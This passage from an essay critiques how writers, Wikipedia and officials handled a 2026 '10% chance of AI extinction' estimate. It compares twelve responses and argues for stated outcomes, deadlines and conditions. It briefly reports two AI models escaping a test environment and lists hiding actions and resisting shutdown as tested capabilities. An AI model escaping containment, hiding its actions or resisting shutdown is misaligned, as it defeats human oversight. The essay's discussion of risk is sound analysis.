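The computer scientist Daniel Lemire made a related complaint in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), calling the claim that AI might soon kill us all "vague and unfalsifiable". That criticism is fair to the claim as he worded it, but less fair to Hubinger's 10% estimate, which has a clear event and deadline. Still, survival until then wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

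Other critics worried more about the effect of frightening people. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalled that in his first year at university, he and some friends ran into a room full of humanities students as a prank and announced that a computer virus was spreading through their machines. The students tore out cables, screamed and fled, and the pranksters couldn't calm anyone down. Willison (2026) quoted Cantrill's main objection to the AI warnings, that explanations of how extinction would happen rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation into the future".

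The story is a good argument for taking care with alarming claims, but Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger apparently believes what he wrote. If an expert believes there is a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying, keeping quiet to avoid a panic would be hard to defend.

Cantrill had made much the same complaint in October 2023. In the slides for his talk *Intelligence is not enough* (2023), he objected to someone putting the risk of extinction at 5% "with zero methodology". The figure in the news in 2026 was twice as high and still had no method behind it.

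In his follow-up, *Fool's Expertise*, Cantrill (2026) argued that Hinton was making claims far outside his field, as he had in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hinton had overlooked how much of a radiologist's work isn't reading images. Cantrill could show that this forecast was wrong because it was about an ordinary profession and had a date attached. One failed forecast is some reason to doubt Hinton's judgement of how AI will affect the world, but it is only weak evidence about extinction.

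Shendruk rejected p(doom) altogether, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". She cited Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the 2022 tournament, and added that taking a median only turns many baseless numbers into one. She dismissed medians too quickly, since taking the median improved accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions, though nobody has shown that it does so for extinction. Her article also includes a table of five people's p(doom)s, with no deadlines, so readers who skip to it will see the kind of list she warns against.

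### What would a correct number be for?

Harford looked for a better number but doubted it would help much. He was one of the few writers to mention AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI-generated forecasts. He reported that its forecast chance of AI killing roughly a billion people was under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The dashboard's first figure for 2050 was 6%, so anyone quoting a figure from it should also give the figure's date. Hubinger's figure is higher than either, even though it is for a worse event with an earlier deadline.

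Harford wrote that people make forecasts for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Sometimes they want to make a better decision, but even an accurate forecast may not be enough for that. He gave the example of a big mainframe manufacturer that forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. Its planners could have got the total right and still made bad decisions, because they hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or games consoles.

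In the same way, a government that somehow learned that the true risk was 10% wouldn't know whether to spend its money on protecting laboratories, power grids or AI companies' own computers. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggested a way to approach that decision. He borrowed a standard formula for risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

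The hazard is how likely the dangerous event is, the exposure is what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall argued that if AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and better public health institutions would reduce the danger whoever designed it. His title comes from a phrase by another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, and Benthall wanted to know which outcomes were supposed to be "similarly bad" to extinction.

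Benthall put no probabilities into his formula, but it shows which experts to ask about each part. He is less convincing when he suggests that AI might merely bring forward a virus that people would eventually have invented anyway, because if the virus arrived ten years early, the world would have had ten fewer years to prepare.

Timothy Gowers had begun writing about extinction risk before the September panic and had to start again when it suddenly became a hot topic. He defined the outcome at the start as extinction caused by AI. He said that a 30% chance within five years wouldn't be an extreme view in some circles, but that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He set out to explain the common arguments, the usual replies and the replies to those. This is slower than exchanging percentages, but it gives readers arguments they can disagree with.

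### Twelve pieces compared

The software developer Armin Ronacher provides the last of twelve pieces to compare. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, mentioned Hubinger's figure, looked up other people's and concluded that extinction wasn't what worried him. The table groups the pieces by what their authors did with the numbers:

| What the author did | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Gave Hubinger's figure with an outcome and a deadline | Axios (first report), Axios (second report), Maxwell, Shendruk, Gold, Harford, Jones |
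| Changed his figure or deadline, or added a condition | Axios (first report), Scribner, Maxwell, Shendruk, Jones |
| Repeated other figures without a deadline | Axios (second report), Scribner, Shendruk, Ronacher, Jones |
| Stated a condition for some estimate or warning | Axios (second report), Scribner, Maxwell |
| Broke the risk into parts | Benthall, without numbers |
| Cited a forecasting group or expert survey | Scribner, Shendruk, Harford |
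| Rejected the number or the reasoning behind it | Cantrill, Shendruk, Gold, Jones |
| Defined the outcome and turned to the arguments | Gowers |

Scribner's explainer for Axios mixes old and new habits. It includes a chart from MIT's expert survey, which specified both a deadline and a condition. The highest estimate in the chart is 21.5%, for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities. Further down, Scribner lists p(doom)s for Yampolskiy, Musk and Amodei with no deadline or condition. A reader might well compare Musk's 20% with the chart's 21.5%, although the survey counted a million deaths as a catastrophe. Scribner also reduces Hubinger's "more than 10%" to a "non-zero chance", a claim almost nobody would dispute.

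In the second Axios report, Christiano warned of permanently losing control *if* developers build superintelligence without better alignment, but he gave no percentage.

The twelve pieces are a small, hand-picked sample, so the table can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Several of the pieces are by programmers with blogs, who probably care more than most people about where a number comes from. A fair measure of press coverage would need every article that a fixed list of newspapers published that week, and a matching set from 2023.

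### Wikipedia's 39 people

Ronacher found his other figures in Wikipedia's "P(doom)" article, and four of the five figures in Shendruk's table also match that article. In November 2026 the article's table listed 39 people, with columns for the percentage, the date and the person's occupation, but none for the outcome being estimated, its deadline or any condition on the estimate.

Editors put those details in notes, and 13 of the 39 entries had one. Only four notes gave a deadline for the outcome: Hubinger's decade, the year 2100, the next hundred years, and, from Christiano's breakdown, ten years after somebody builds powerful AI. Three people were listed at 50%. Christiano's figure was for doom soon after AI reaches human level. The figure for Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Safety Institute, applied only if somebody creates superintelligence. The entry for the entrepreneur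 Emad Mostaque had no note.

The table also lists numbers for people who declined to give one. Demis Hassabis, who called it nonsense to put a probability on doom, appears as ">0%". Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, appears as "10–90%". The note quotes him as writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in one particular scenario below 10% or above 90%. The table presents this criticism of other people's confidence as his own estimate.

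The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio is listed at 20%, with a note that gives some of the inputs. He put the chance that AI would reach human level within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or people would turn it against humanity at scale at more than 50%. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have had at least one other reason to lower the total, such as a chance that humanity would survive the attack.

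Recent entries show signs of change, however. All four dated since Hubinger's post, including his own, have a note about the outcome, the deadline or a condition. Only nine of the other 35 entries have a note of any kind. One of the four is from the software engineer known as 15, who posted a bare "<1%" on 9 September. The next day 15 restated it as the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI, and said it assumed people would keep finding ways to intervene.

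It is hard to know what caused this. Editors may take more trouble over recent entries, and 15 may have been answering a follower's question. The encyclopedia article's introduction is better evidence that one of the responses had an effect. It warns that p(doom) is ambiguous and cites Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, in which King urged people to drop the term.

### What officials and companies wrote down

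In December 2023 Chuck Schumer asked a group of experts for their p(doom)s, and in September 2026 at least one politician was still using such a number. Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against using extinction estimates this way, although calling for a treaty does not by itself restrict anyone's freedom.

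The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, took a different approach in the finding that Scribner cited. It concluded that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Scribner then listed what AI would need to do much better, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, all of which researchers can test. A judgement about today's systems also goes out of date quickly, so readers need to know which systems the report covered.

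Anthropic's own safety report from August described a risk in words. According to Maxwell, the company rated as low the risk that highly capable AI would carry out research by itself with catastrophic results. It was less confident of this than before, and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". If the company also calls the risk "low" in its next report, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its estimate has risen tenfold.

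The 2026 proposals to slow AI development seem to depend more on what AI systems can do than on anyone's p(doom). In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune links the letter to two OpenAI models escaping from a test environment. The letter came out weeks before Hubinger's post, so his number can't have prompted it.

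Within days of the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Ronacher describes the essay's main scenario as persistent botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that nobody can shut down. Amodei proposed that an outside evaluator, METR, check the companies' work. He also wrote that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be a military disaster.

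Ronacher disliked the plan, partly because METR has close ties to both companies and partly because the plan would leave a few American firms in charge. He thought that making companies release their models openly would be a fairer way to slow them down. Neither his objections nor the parts of the plan he describes depend on whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 25%.

Rivals who don't trust each other need a limit that both can check, such as one on a test result or the size of a data centre. Neither can check the other's probability estimate, and each would have an incentive to announce whichever number suited it.

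Capability tests still require judgement. Suppose companies agree to pause whenever an AI system can do a month of a skilled engineer's work without help. Someone chose a month rather than a week or a year, presumably because they thought the danger beyond that point was too high. That is a conditional estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes down a percentage. Publishing the estimate would let outsiders ask why the limit was set there and whether it should change after the next incident.
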